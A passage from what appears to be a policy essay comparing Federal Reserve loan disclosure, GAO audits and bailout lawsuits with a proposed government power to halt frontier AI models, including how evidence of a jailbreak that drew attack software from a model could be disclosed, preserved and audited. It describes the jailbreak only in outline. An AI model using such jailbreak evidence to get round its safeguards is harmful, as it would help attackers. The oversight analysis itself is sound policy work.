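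A federal appeals court ruled for the news organisations in March 2010. The Act protects confidential business information that an agency obtains from someone else, but the judges held that a loan record is the Fed's own information about its decision. A group of large banks appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case on 21 March 2011. The Fed released the discount window records ten days later.

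Congress had already forced the Fed to release most of the other records through the Dodd-Frank Act, which required it to publish details of its crisis programmes and submit to an audit of them. On 1 December 2010 the Fed released details of more than 21,000 transactions, including those of the auctions and the Section 13(3) facilities. It left out discount window loans, so Bloomberg still needed to win its case to get those records.

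The court-ordered release did the borrowers no obvious harm. *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* (Kleymenova, 2013) compared banks that had used the window with similar banks that had not. Over four days around the release, the borrowers' shares gained 1.10% relative to the others. They could also issue bonds at yields 1.16 percentage points lower. By then most of these loans were two or three years old, and a bank that had survived the crisis no longer looked likely to fail. In 1932, by contrast, the public had read the first names within weeks of the loans.

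Even so, the banks on the list went on to hold more cash and other liquid assets and fewer risky assets, which Kleymenova interprets as an effort to avoid needing the window again. Some of that caution is welcome, since a bank with more cash is less exposed to a run. But a bank determined never to use the window again may also cut lending to its customers or ask for help too late.

### The present delays

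The Fed's seven-day report to two congressional committees on a Section 13(3) loan must include the justification for the loan, the borrower's name, and the date, amount and terms. *Revisions to the Federal Reserve's Emergency Lending Rules*, which quotes the statute, adds that the 30-day updates must cover the collateral and the expected cost to taxpayers. If the Fed's chair asks in writing, only the committees' chairs and senior minority members see the borrowers' names. According to the Congressional Research Service, the public learns the names one year after the facility closes.

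The Fed discloses ordinary discount window loans after about two years. In 2025, it released its records for the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. In March 2025, it also published records of all 9,812 loans from the Bank Term Funding Program, as soon as the programme formally ended, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

These delays have not ended the stigma. In *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) examined overnight loans between banks from 2014 to 2024 and found that many banks paid more than the discount window charged around each financial disturbance. In the year after First Republic Bank failed in May 2023, small American banks took more than half of their overnight loans at rates above the window's, which cost them nearly $500 million in extra interest.

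It is harder to say whether the disclosure law made stigma worse. Stanley Fischer (2016), then the Fed's vice chair, thought in *Discount Window Stigma* that some of Dodd-Frank's reporting rules might. But stigma was already strong in 2007, when the Fed published no names. Banks may also fear a leak next week more than an official list in two years. The Fed seems to have taken that fear seriously in 2020, when it stopped publishing separate weekly totals for each district.

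Hal Scott (2026), in *Stigma and the Discount Window*, doubts that stigma matters much. Discount window loans require collateral and overnight loans between banks do not, so a bank might pay more for an interbank loan to keep its collateral free. The high rates are also concentrated among small banks, and only 1.6% of overnight interbank lending in that year cost more than the window. Scott's main complaint is that nobody has shown that stigma caused a bank to fail. Silicon Valley Bank did try to borrow from the window before it collapsed, and total borrowing from the window rose from $4.6 billion to $152 billion within a week.

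The objection about collateral is only partly convincing. Most of what banks pledge at the window is assets such as consumer loans, which private lenders rarely accept, so banks give up little by pledging them. The surge to $152 billion is also weaker evidence than it appears, because First Republic took most of it, according to the transaction records (ABA Banking Journal (2025)). A bank close to failure will borrow no matter what people think, so its borrowing is little evidence of whether healthier banks waited too long. Scott is right that research on that question is missing.

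### Britain's secret loans

In October 2008, a year after the run on Northern Rock, the Bank of England secretly lent to two of the country's largest banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). Together, the loans peaked at about £62 billion that month. Both banks had repaid them by January 2009, but the Bank did not reveal the loans until 24 November 2009, when it told a parliamentary committee.

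The secrecy gave the government time to put new capital into the banks, but it also misled people who had decisions to make. In November 2008 the shareholders of Lloyds, a rival bank, approved the purchase of HBOS without knowing that HBOS depended on emergency loans. Some later sued. In 2019 an English judge held that Lloyds should have told them about the support, but he rejected their claim because they could not show that fuller information would have stopped the deal.

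Ian Plenderleith, a former Bank of England executive, reviewed the loans for the Bank's governing body and reported in October 2012 that they had achieved their purpose. A separate review by Bill Winters, published the same year, considered whether stigma had made the crisis worse. Scott notes that Winters could not tell how much of the banks' costly behaviour came from reluctance to use the Bank's facilities. Both reviews appeared about four years after the events, too late to change the decisions but in time to influence the Bank's rules.

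### What a halt can keep secret

The overseer cannot hide an AI halt the way a central bank can hide a loan. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, its customers found out as soon as the model stopped responding. If the overseer had ordered silence, customers would have had to guess whether the cause was a government order, a cyberattack or a technical fault. Anyone about to invest in the developer would also lack information relevant to their decision, as the Lloyds shareholders did.

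Publishing the evidence carries a separate risk, because others could copy a jailbreak it describes. Publication may be unsafe even after the halted developer has repaired its own model, since the same jailbreak might work on a competitor's. The overseer should therefore warn other developers privately and give them time to test their models. If a company has published a model's weights, nobody can repair every copy, so a rule that required a complete repair before publication would keep the evidence secret forever.

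A bank can avoid disclosure by not borrowing, whereas an AI developer cannot decline a halt. Stigma still matters for AI, but earlier, when companies decide whether to look for dangers and report them. Amazon's researchers voluntarily reported the jailbreak that led to the June order, and Anthropic has since promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly. If the government published such reports within weeks, companies might stop sending them, much as new applicants stopped coming forward in 1932. Kleymenova's results suggest that some might test less thoroughly even if disclosure did them no real damage.

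The overseer could therefore name the halted company at once but wait a year or two before publicly naming whoever reported the danger. Congressional committees should still learn that name immediately, because the source might be a competitor with a commercial reason to exaggerate.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) exempts outside auditors' assessments and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act once they are disclosed to the Under Secretary. This should encourage developers to be frank with auditors, but the exemption has no end date, so a journalist could not use Bloomberg's method to get an assessment even ten years later.

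That exemption does not cover a halt order itself. The appeals court's reasoning in the Bloomberg case would help a journalist who asked for a provisional order, since the order records the government's own decision. The government could still rely on other exemptions, such as the one for classified information. And Bloomberg waited almost three years for its records, so a publication date set by law would be much better than having to sue.

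### A timetable for publication

Section 8 handles the publication of final orders fairly well. The Secretary may remove trade secrets, details of safeguards and material that could endanger public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and justify removing it.

The bill is weaker on timing. It sets no deadline for publishing a final order and no date for restoring the missing passages. The Secretary does not have to publish a decision refusing to lift a halt, which is the kind outsiders would most want to examine. The bill also does not require a provisional order to ever be published, although the developer could release its own copy, in which case the public might hear only the company's side.

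Central bank practice suggests releasing the information in stages:

| Time | What the overseer would release | What Section 8 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | To the public: the model, the activities halted, the general kind of danger and the expiry date | Nothing to the public |
| Within 3 days | To congressional committees: all the evidence, including the prompts and the model's answers | The order, its preliminary basis and any technical assessment |
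| Within 7 days | To the public: the reasons, without the method | Nothing until a final order, which might come on day 44 |
| 14 days after the repair, or on day 180 if that is earlier | To the public: the full reasons and test results | The final order, with redactions that may be permanent |

Under this timetable, the public would have learned of the June 2026 order on 12 June and read the government's reasons by 19 June. If the government had counted the flaw as fixed when it lifted the controls on 30 June, the full evidence would have come out on 14 July. If officials had insisted that the flaw remained, they could have kept the evidence secret until 9 December.

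The 180-day limit is a compromise. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. An AI jailbreak may take longer to deal with if it affects several companies' models. But the Fed's two-year delay is probably longer than most frontier models stay on the market, so the debate over a halt would end before the public saw the evidence.

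A few passages may still be dangerous after 180 days. The Secretary could ask a judge to keep those sealed for another fixed period, but would have to show how each one would help an attacker. Without a judge's approval, the evidence would become public automatically, so an official couldn't keep an embarrassing mistake secret by never declaring the flaw fixed.

The committee arrangements also need to change. Section 8 sends halt orders to the commerce and judiciary committees and allows a classified annex, but it leaves out the intelligence committees, whose staff are used to handling secret evidence about cyberattacks. A small group drawn from all of these committees, with technical advisers cleared to read the prompts, could assess the evidence better than a larger group of members who see only a summary.

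Delay also gives officials time to revise their justification. To prevent this, the Secretary could publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence file on the first day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. It reveals nothing about the jailbreak, but when the file is released months later, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the file hasn't changed. A fingerprint published on the evening of the June order would have shown whether the government already had a written case.

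## Audits: the Government Accountability Office and the campaign to audit the Fed

Even when a digital fingerprint proves that nobody has altered a file, someone still has to judge its contents. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) often does this, investigating for Congress how federal agencies spend money and use their powers. In 2010 Congress ordered GAO to audit the Fed's crisis lending. Some members have campaigned since 2009 to let GAO examine interest-rate decisions too.

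### What GAO may examine

The Comptroller General heads GAO for a single 15-year term and can be removed by Congress but not by the President. GAO publishes findings and recommendations, but it cannot fine an agency or overturn a decision. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO could therefore review an AI halt afterwards but could not be the second party whose consent a halt requires.

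Until 1978 GAO could audit only the work the Fed did as the Treasury's agent, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-318*. A law of that year opened the Fed's bank supervision and payment systems to GAO. The U.S. Code's *Title 31* keeps these subjects closed:

- dealings with foreign central banks, foreign governments and international lenders
- deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy, including discount window loans and trading in government bonds
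- transactions that the Fed's monetary policy committee directs
- internal discussions about any of these

The campaigners want GAO to evaluate the Fed's policies. The exclusions from GAO's audits have little to do with bookkeeping, since, according to the Congressional Research Service, a private accounting firm already audits the Fed's financial statements every year.

The Dodd-Frank Act made a partial exception for emergency lending. GAO may now audit any Section 13(3) programme, but only to assess its accounts and internal controls, its collateral rules, its use of contractors, and whether it improperly favoured particular borrowers. The exception does not let GAO judge whether the Fed should have opened the programme.

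### The 2011 audit

The same Act ordered a one-time audit of emergency lending between December 2007 and July 2010. GAO published the results in *Federal Reserve System* (2011), exactly a year after the Act became law. The audit covered the Section 13(3) facilities, the rescues of single companies, the Term Auction Facility, currency swaps with foreign central banks and purchases of mortgage securities. It left out ordinary discount window loans because Congress had given GAO no authority over those made before the Act.

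The auditors read the Fed's authorisations, interviewed its staff and examined every contract worth more than $500,000. They reviewed the accounts by checking the working papers of Deloitte, the Fed's outside auditor, rather than repeating its audit. They found no significant accounting problems, and none of the closed programmes had lost money.

GAO was more critical of how officials had used their discretion. The Reserve Banks had awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million. They awarded eight of the ten largest without competition, mostly because of urgency. The New York Fed relied on the federal criminal conflict-of-interest law because its own code of conduct did not specifically forbid staff to invest in some of the non-banks it was rescuing. It also hired firms that might have conflicts of their own, and in some cases did not inspect their safeguards until as late as a year into the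 contract.

The records had gaps too. The Reserve Banks had restricted at least 30 institutions' access to the Term Auction Facility because of worries about their finances. In a few programmes, staff had no written procedure for such decisions, so the Fed could not be sure it had treated similar borrowers alike. In 2009 the New York Fed let one company keep selling debt to the Commercial Paper Funding Facility after a change in the terms had probably made it ineligible. Staff told the auditors they had consulted the Board in Washington but had kept no record of it.

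GAO made seven recommendations, and the Fed promised to "strongly consider" how to respond.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Seek competition for urgent contracts and limit their length | New purchasing guidelines in June 2013 |
| Review the rules on employees' conflicts of interest | Tighter limits on share ownership in July 2011 |
| Finish a policy on contractors' conflicts | New York Fed purchasing policy in August 2013 |
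| Record the justification for each use of Section 13(3) | Lending rule of December 2015 |
| Guide staff on restricting riskier borrowers | Settled by the design of the 2020 programmes |
| Track possible losses across all programmes | Done for the 2020 programmes |
| List the decisions that Reserve Banks must take to the Board | Still open |

GAO closed two of these recommendations only after the next crisis. In 2020 the Fed published terms for each programme that the Reserve Banks could not vary. GAO accepted this as a solution because staff no longer had discretion that they could use inconsistently. The recommendation that remains open concerns the gap that the commercial paper case exposed. GAO asked about it again in June 2021, received no new information and could not compel an answer.

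### Where the $16 trillion figure comes from

GAO put the peak of the Fed's emergency lending at a little over $1 trillion. On the day GAO published the audit, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced that the Fed had provided more than $16 trillion in assistance, which was more than the US economy produced in a year.

Both numbers come from the same audit. The larger one counts each renewal of a loan as a new loan, as the $13 trillion that Warren and Vitter cited appears to do. The effect is clear from three invented borrowers, each of which owes the Fed $10 billion for as long as it has a loan:

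| Borrower | Sum of all loans, $ billion | Most owed at once, $ billion | Adjusted for length, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan for a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One loan for 73 days | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| An overnight loan, renewed every night for a year | 3,650 | 10 | 10 |

The last column multiplies each loan by the fraction of a year it lasted. GAO printed tables with and without this adjustment, but the larger, unadjusted total got the attention. Nearly $9 trillion of that total was overnight loans to bond dealers from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, whose outstanding loans peaked at $130 billion, according to GAO.

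Statistics on AI halts could mislead in the same way. Under the FRONTIER Act, keeping a model offline for a year would require a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, which a critic could report as five halts.

### From Ron Paul to the bills of 2025

Ron Paul, a Republican congressman from Texas who wanted to abolish the Fed, introduced the first "Audit the Fed" bill in 2009, which would have removed the exclusions in the 1978 law. Sanders, on the left, led a similar effort in the Senate, and the House put a version of Paul's proposal into its financial reform bill. The Senate preferred Sanders's compromise, the one-time audit of emergency lending. Central Banking's *Fed could win fight on monetary policy audit* relays a report that House Democrats would accept an audit that left out monetary policy, and that version became law.

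| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Senate | Sanders's one-time audit of emergency lending | 96–0 |
| May 2010 | Senate | Vitter's wider audit, including monetary policy | 37–62 |
| July 2012 | House | Paul's full audit | 327–98 |
| September 2014 | House | Full audit | 333–92 |
| January 2016 | Senate | Motion to proceed towards a vote on a full audit | 53–44, with 60 needed |

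The campaign continues in Congress, where Representative Thomas Massie reintroduced the House bill in 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Massie's *Rep. Massie Reintroduces H.R. 24 to Audit the Federal Reserve* (2025). That July, Rand Paul, Ron Paul's son, introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2327* (2025) with six other Republicans, which would give GAO 12 months to complete a full audit. Congress Docket's *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's last action as 11 December 2025, at the committee stage.

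Supporters of an audit argue that an unelected body with so much power should have to explain itself. "No institution holds more power over the future of the American economy," Rand Paul said in *Risch, Paul Introduce Bill to Audit the Fed* (Office of Sen. Risch, 2025). *Central Bank Undersight* (Levin and Skinner, 2024) makes a more careful argument from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate the value of money. Congress handed that power to the Fed and shielded its decisions from political interference, but the paper argues that Congress still has a duty to oversee how the Fed uses it.

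Central bankers reply that such audits would let Congress put pressure on interest-rate decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Janet Yellen objected as Fed chair that a GAO audit would politicise monetary policy. A rise in interest rates makes mortgages more expensive at once, while the fall in inflation may take a year or more. If members of Congress could send in auditors the month after every unpopular rise, Fed officials might put off rises that the economy needed, even if GAO never overruled a decision.

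The sponsors have given the Fed some reason to worry. *Sens. Rick Scott, Rand Paul Lead Effort to Audit the Fed* (2025), from Scott's office, promotes the bill alongside complaints about Jerome Powell and "soaring interest rates". An audit that senators demand because they dislike current rates would be hard to keep separate from the next rate decision. That is a reason to limit when audits happen and what they cover, but it doesn't justify closing everything to auditors. The 2011 audit examined emergency loans after most of the programmes had closed, and it did not cover interest rates.

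### Reviews of the 2020 and 2023 programmes

Later reviews came faster. The CARES Act required GAO to report on the lending programmes that the Act financed, and GAO published its first report in December 2020, while the programmes were still open. GAO found that few borrowers had used them and that credit had generally become easier to get.

In April 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, GAO published a preliminary review of that failure and Signature Bank's. GAO blamed the banks' risky strategies and poor management, and found that supervisors had noticed problems but had not made the banks fix them in time. The review focused on supervision, not on the Bank Term Funding Program, which GAO has the power to audit under the Dodd-Frank Act.

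The deposit guarantees of that weekend triggered a separate GAO review. Whenever officials use that emergency power, GAO must report to Congress on the basis for the decision and its likely effect on how banks and depositors behave. The review is automatic, so members of Congress cannot prevent it by failing to request it.

### What the FRONTIER Act asks GAO to do

Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report each year on the licensed outside auditors that the largest AI developers would have to hire. The reports would cover how many auditors there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry, according to the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill does not require GAO to review the Secretary's halts.

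GAO could review a halt anyway. Its general powers cover the Commerce Department, and the Fed's exclusions don't apply there. But GAO would have to choose to do so, or a committee would have to ask for a review, and the request might look like an attack on one party's Secretary. Congress could avoid this by copying the rule on deposit guarantees and requiring a GAO report within 180 days of the end of every halt. A halt that the Secretary kept renewing would need a report after its first year.

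Auditing a halt only after it ends would address much of the central bankers' objection, because members of Congress could not use the audit to push for a particular decision during the halt. The Secretary would still know that an audit was coming.

### Records an auditor would need

An auditor of a loan can read the contract years later, but an AI model may have changed within days. Anthropic trained a new classifier while its models were offline in June 2026, so anyone testing Fable 5 that July would have tested a different system from the one Lutnick halted. Section 8 doesn't require anyone to preserve the original. Congress could require the overseer and the developer to keep:

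- a sealed copy of the model and its safeguards as they stood when the order took effect
- every prompt and answer from the government's tests, including failed attempts, with the settings used
- results from the same tests on competing models
- a timed log of calls and meetings with the developer, its competitors and other officials
- the narrower orders that the overseer considered, and the reasons for rejecting them
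- the financial interests of the officials and outside testers involved

The failed attempts matter because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If testers tried a jailbreak 200 times and got working attack software six times, a file containing only the six successes would make the jailbreak look far more reliable than it was. With the full record, an auditor could repeat the 200 attempts on the sealed copy. Three or nine successes would be consistent with the government's result, while 60 would suggest that one of the tests had gone wrong.

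The log would prevent a repeat of the commercial paper case, in which the auditors had only the staff's word that a consultation took place. It would also have helped with the June order, since officials and Anthropic still disagree about how much warning the company received and whether it refused to act.

### Who could do the audit

GAO has some of what the work requires. It has staff with security clearances who review classified weapons programmes, it set up a science and technology team in 2019, and it published a framework for auditing AI systems in 2021. Testing whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack takes more specialised skills, and AI companies can pay people with those skills far more than GAO can.

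The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has that expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department and helped assess Anthropic's repairs in June, so it would be checking its own work. The bill's licensed auditors depend on developers for their fees. The Energy Department's national laboratories look more suitable because they have large computers and scientists with security clearances. Like the Center, they belong to the executive branch, but they answer to a different Secretary. GAO could supervise a laboratory as it repeated the tests, much as GAO relied on Deloitte's accounts in 2011 after checking how Deloitte had reached them.

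GAO could find it harder to get access than to find experts. It can inspect agencies' records but has no general right to enter a private company and run its model, and Section 7 does not add one. The executive branch can also withhold some records, and in 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's lawsuit seeking papers on the Vice President's energy policy group. If the law required the Secretary to give GAO a sealed copy of the evidence on the first day of a halt, GAO would not have to sue for it later.

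### Auditing a decision made in doubt

In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage before a court could rule, and halting first makes sense if the chance of danger is above about 3.5%. An official would therefore be right to halt models with a 5% chance of being dangerous, even though 19 out of 20 would turn out to be harmless. An auditor who counted only the halts of harmless models would wrongly fault this policy.

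The four subjects that the Dodd-Frank Act permits GAO to review suggest a better approach. GAO could check whether the test results were real, whether the overseer followed the required steps, whether anyone involved had a conflict of interest, and whether the overseer treated similar models alike. It could also check whether the overseer recorded a risk estimate before acting and whether the evidence on file supported that estimate. The official and Congress would still decide how much risk to accept.

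A well-documented decision can still be a bad one. Repeating the tests partly guards against this, because an overseer who had exaggerated the danger would have trouble explaining results that nobody could reproduce.

GAO should also examine cases in which the Secretary did not act on a warning. The bill's twice-yearly reports to Congress would list the orders the Secretary issued but not the warnings the Secretary rejected. Suppose outside auditors referred 40 models in five years and the Secretary halted four. If GAO reviewed only those four, the Secretary could avoid criticism by halting fewer models. A random sample of the other 36 would show whether the Secretary had ignored evidence as strong as that behind the four halts.

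## Lawsuits and compensation: AIG, Northern Rock and Credit Suisse

An audit can show that a halt was a mistake, but GAO cannot make anyone pay for it. A company that wants to recover its losses has to sue or rely on a law that promises compensation. Investors in three rescued financial firms sought compensation after 2008. Two groups received nothing because their shares would have been worthless without public help, and the third is still waiting.

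### The price of the AIG loan

On Friday 12 September 2008, the insurer AIG told the New York Fed that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. It had guaranteed other firms against losses on mortgage investments, and as prices fell those firms demanded cash. By the end of the weekend AIG needed more than $75 billion. On Tuesday the Fed's Board approved a loan of up to $85 billion under Section 13(3).

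The terms of AIG's loan were harsh. According to the trial judge, Wheeler (2015), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*, AIG had to pay 12% interest, plus several fees, while other troubled firms such as Morgan Stanley paid about 3.5%. The government replaced AIG's chief executive. It also took 79.9% of the company for $500,000 and the promise of the loan, and would keep those shares after AIG repaid the loan. AIG's directors accepted, with one dissent, because the alternative was bankruptcy, and its ordinary shareholders never got to vote on the deal.

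AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. According to the appeal judgment in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost and Wallach, 2017), the government sold its shares in 2011 and 2012 for a gain of at least $17.6 billion. Wheeler put the profit at $22.7 billion.

### An illegal demand and no damages

Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. Almost 275,000 other shareholders joined the case, and Starr's expert valued the lost shares at $35.4 billion.

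Starr made two alternative claims under the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution. The first was a taking, in which the government lawfully takes private property for public use and owes "just compensation". The second was an illegal exaction. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Revisiting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Takings Lawsuits* quotes Wheeler's definition: the government makes someone give up property it has no authority to demand, in return for something it may lawfully do. One act cannot be both, because a taking requires legal authority and an illegal exaction lacks it.

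After a 37-day trial, Wheeler ruled that Section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest but not take shares. The Fed's lawyers had doubted that it could take them. The day after the Board approved the loan, an outside lawyer for the New York Fed wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". Officials put the shares in a trust for the Treasury's benefit, which Wheeler regarded as an attempt to get around the law. He also rejected the defence that AIG had agreed to the terms, because a company's consent cannot make an illegal demand legal.

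The shareholders still got nothing. Courts measure compensation by what the owner lost, so the Treasury's profit did not count. Without the loan, the shareholders would most likely have been left with "100 percent of nothing", as one of AIG's advisers put it, because the company would have gone bankrupt that week.

This result depends on what one compares the loan with. Suppose a company's shares would be worth nothing without a loan and $50 billion with a lawful one, and the government takes 80% of them. The shareholders keep $10 billion, so they are $10 billion better off than with no loan but $40 billion worse off than with a lawful loan. Wheeler compared the AIG loan with no loan, which is reasonable because the Fed had no duty to lend. But by that reasoning, an official can attach any illegal condition to a rescue without liability for damages, provided the borrower is desperate enough.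 Wheeler found this troubling and admitted that the government could set such terms "without fear of reprisal".

The Federal Reserve (2015) replied the same day that its actions had been "legal, proper and effective" and that its terms had been suitably tough. In 2017 the appeals court dismissed the shareholders' claims over the government's shares. It held that if AIG had issued new shares for too little, the injury was to AIG, whose board had refused to sue. The court therefore cancelled Wheeler's finding of illegality and did not rule on damages. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, so nearly ten years after the loan there was no binding answer on whether the Fed could take the shares.

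Under the 2017 ruling, investors in an AI developer would also normally have to rely on the company's board to sue if a halt reduced the value of their shares. The board might decide not to sue if it needs the government's goodwill for its next model.

### Northern Rock: a value fixed by assumption

Britain nationalised the mortgage lender Northern Rock in February 2008, five months after the run on it. By then the bank depended on £27 billion of public loans and £29 billion of guarantees, according to Brick Court Chambers. The government appointed an independent valuer to decide what to pay shareholders, but, according to CMS's *Northern Rock judicial review claim fails*, the valuer had to assume that the state had withdrawn all its help, that the bank could not continue in business, and that it was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. On that basis the shares were worth nothing,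 and a tribunal upheld the valuation in 2011.

The shareholders had already challenged the assumptions themselves. They argued that the scheme guaranteed them almost nothing even though the bank still had considerable assets (Head of Legal, *The Northern Rock case in the Court of Appeal*, 2009). The Treasury replied that Northern Rock had no right to public help and would have been insolvent without it. The High Court agreed that shareholders could not claim value that public money had created. It added that any failure by regulators did not help their case, because the bank's managers were mainly responsible for its insolvency (Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP & Ors v Treasury Commissioners (2009)* summarises the judgment). The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in July 2009.

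These assumptions can be unfair to the owners of a solvent bank. In the earlier invented example, a central bank loan preserved all $8 million of a sound bank's capital. If the government had then nationalised that bank and valued it as though the loan had never been made, the valuer would have found a shortfall of $2 million, and the owners would have received nothing for a bank whose loans were all good. The rule stops investors from buying shares in a failing bank to profit from its rescue, but it does so by treating illiquid banks as insolvent.

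### Credit Suisse: cancelling the order

On 19 March 2023, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion during its emergency sale to UBS. These were Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which pay high interest because a bank may write them off if it gets into specified kinds of trouble. Bondholders normally get paid before shareholders, but the shareholders received about CHF 3 billion of UBS shares while the AT1 holders received nothing.

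About 3,000 parties appealed FINMA's order in 360 proceedings, according to Bahar (2025). In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked the order in a leading case. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) gives the court's two main reasons. The first was that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so the event that would have allowed a write-off under the bond contracts had not happened. The second was that the emergency rule FINMA also relied on was unconstitutional.

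FINMA (2025) defended the write-off as part of a rescue that needed extraordinary state support, and appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. The lower court has suspended the other cases until that appeal is decided. On 10 March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to let three bondholders see confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026).

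The bondholders have got further than Starr partly because the court was deciding whether to cancel an order, not how much to award in damages. It did not have to decide what the bonds would have been worth if Credit Suisse had collapsed, which might well have been nothing. But the bondholders have not yet received any money from the ruling. The court left the consequences for later, and it is unclear who would pay. A fund manager quoted in Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) ruled out both UBS and the taxpayer. Proud (2025), in *How Credit Suisse's CoCos could rise from the dead*, thinks UBS could be liable, even though it did not make the decision.

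If a court cancelled an AI halt, the developer could sell the model again, but it would need compensation for the weeks of business it had lost.

### Why a halted developer is in a different position

AIG's shareholders received no compensation because the government had saved their company. A healthy AI developer, by contrast, would have kept earning money if the government had done nothing. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 on the day of the June order and would presumably have kept selling it. The rule that compensation depends only on the owner's loss hurt Starr but would help a developer, because a halt costs the company a great deal and earns the government nothing.

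The same reasoning could still reduce an award. When the government rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, it made them close car dealerships. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the dealers had to show their franchises would have kept some value without the rescue. A developer would similarly have to show that its model would have stayed on sale without the order. If the model was dangerous, the developer might have had to withdraw it anyway.

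### Takings law and temporary bans

A bigger obstacle is that American courts rarely treat a temporary ban as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that two bans, which stopped owners near Lake Tahoe from building anything for a total of 32 months, were not automatically takings. Judges instead weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the kind of action the government took, and they look at the property's value over its whole life.

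An 18-day halt would probably fail this test, because it takes up about 5% of the life of a model that stays on the market for a year. A longer halt would be harder to dismiss, because models lose value much faster than land. A provisional and a final order under Section 8 could together last 134 days, or 37% of the same model's life.

A wartime case is even less encouraging for developers. In October 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to mines producing metals needed for the war. The order lasted until 1945. Gold mining endangered nobody, yet the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the owners were owed nothing, because the government had neither taken over the mines nor used them. In 1951 the Court had required the government to compensate a coal company after officials seized and ran its mine. A developer would therefore have a much better claim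 if officials took over its servers to run the model than if they ordered it to switch the model off.

Wheeler held that an unauthorised act cannot be a taking, so a developer that proved a halt illegal might defeat its own claim to compensation. An appeals court softened this rule in 2024 when it let landlords seek compensation for a pandemic ban on evictions, although the Supreme Court had said that the agency that imposed the ban almost certainly lacked the power to do so.

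An illegal exaction claim would not usually work either, because a halt gives the government no money or property. It might work if an official demanded, say, free computing power in exchange for lifting the halt. The developer's consent would probably not defeat the claim, since Wheeler drew that rule from older cases that are still good law.

### Immunity and the silence of Section 8

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government for money unless Congress allows it. Congress allows claims for takings and many claims for negligence. But it excluded negligence claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, which would cover most halts, and it also excluded claims for losses caused by quarantines. Courts rarely let anyone sue a federal official personally over a decision of this kind.

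Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill contains no compensation clause, so a developer that wins in court under the bill can get a restriction lifted but not damages.

A takings claim would not depend on Section 8, because the Constitution itself requires payment. It might be the only claim a developer could bring after a short provisional order, which judges could not otherwise review. The claim accepts that the order was lawful and seeks only money, so the judge would not have to set the order aside. The developer would still have to overcome the Lake Tahoe and gold mine rulings.

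The bill gives immunity only to licensed outside auditors, and only for losses that result when a catastrophic risk "materializes". This would protect an auditor who missed a real danger from almost all claims. It would not protect an auditor whose mistaken report led the Secretary to halt a harmless model, because no catastrophe would have occurred. That auditor might have other defences, since the bill requires such reports. But an auditor who was unsure would have a financial reason to say nothing, even though the system relies on early warnings. Congress could fix this by protecting reports made in good faith.

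### Damages for an 18-day halt

Suppose Congress did promise compensation, and the government halted a harmless model for 18 days. The following figures are invented:

- The model brings in $20 million a day. During the halt, customers spend $6 million of that on the developer's older models instead, so the developer loses $14 million a day.
- The developer saves 40% of any lost revenue because it uses less computing power and electricity.
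- Some customers stay away after the halt, which costs another $2 million a day in revenue for 60 days.
- Without the order, the developer would have taken the model offline for three days to repair a minor flaw.

| Item | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost during the halt | 18 × 14 | 252.0 |
| Running costs saved | 40% of 252 | −100.8 |
| Later losses, after savings | 60 × 2 × 60% | 72.0 |
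| Days the model would have been offline anyway | 3 × 14 × 60% | −25.2 |
| Compensation | | 198.0 |

The last deduction would cause the most argument. In the case of Fable 5, government lawyers could say that a responsible company would have withdrawn the model until its new classifier was ready. Anthropic would reply that it could have made the repair while the model stayed on sale. If the invented developer would have stayed offline for all 18 days anyway, the award would fall to $72 million at most. An auditor's tests on a sealed copy of the model would help settle the dispute.

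Revenue would also be hard to estimate for a new model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order came. A court could use sales from the first month after the model returned, though publicity about the halt might raise them.

Customers would lose money too. In the earlier invented example, an 18-day halt cost the developer and its customers $360 million in total. On the present figures, the developer's share is $223.2 million before deducting the three days, so customers lost $136.8 million. Compensating every customer would mean assessing thousands of small claims, so a law would probably cover only the developer, which could pass some of the money on through refunds.

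### Would payment discourage justified halts?

Compensation spreads the cost of a safety measure across the public and makes the government pay for mistakes that officials might otherwise ignore. But the prospect of paying can also deter officials from acting when the evidence is uncertain, which is when a halt power matters most.

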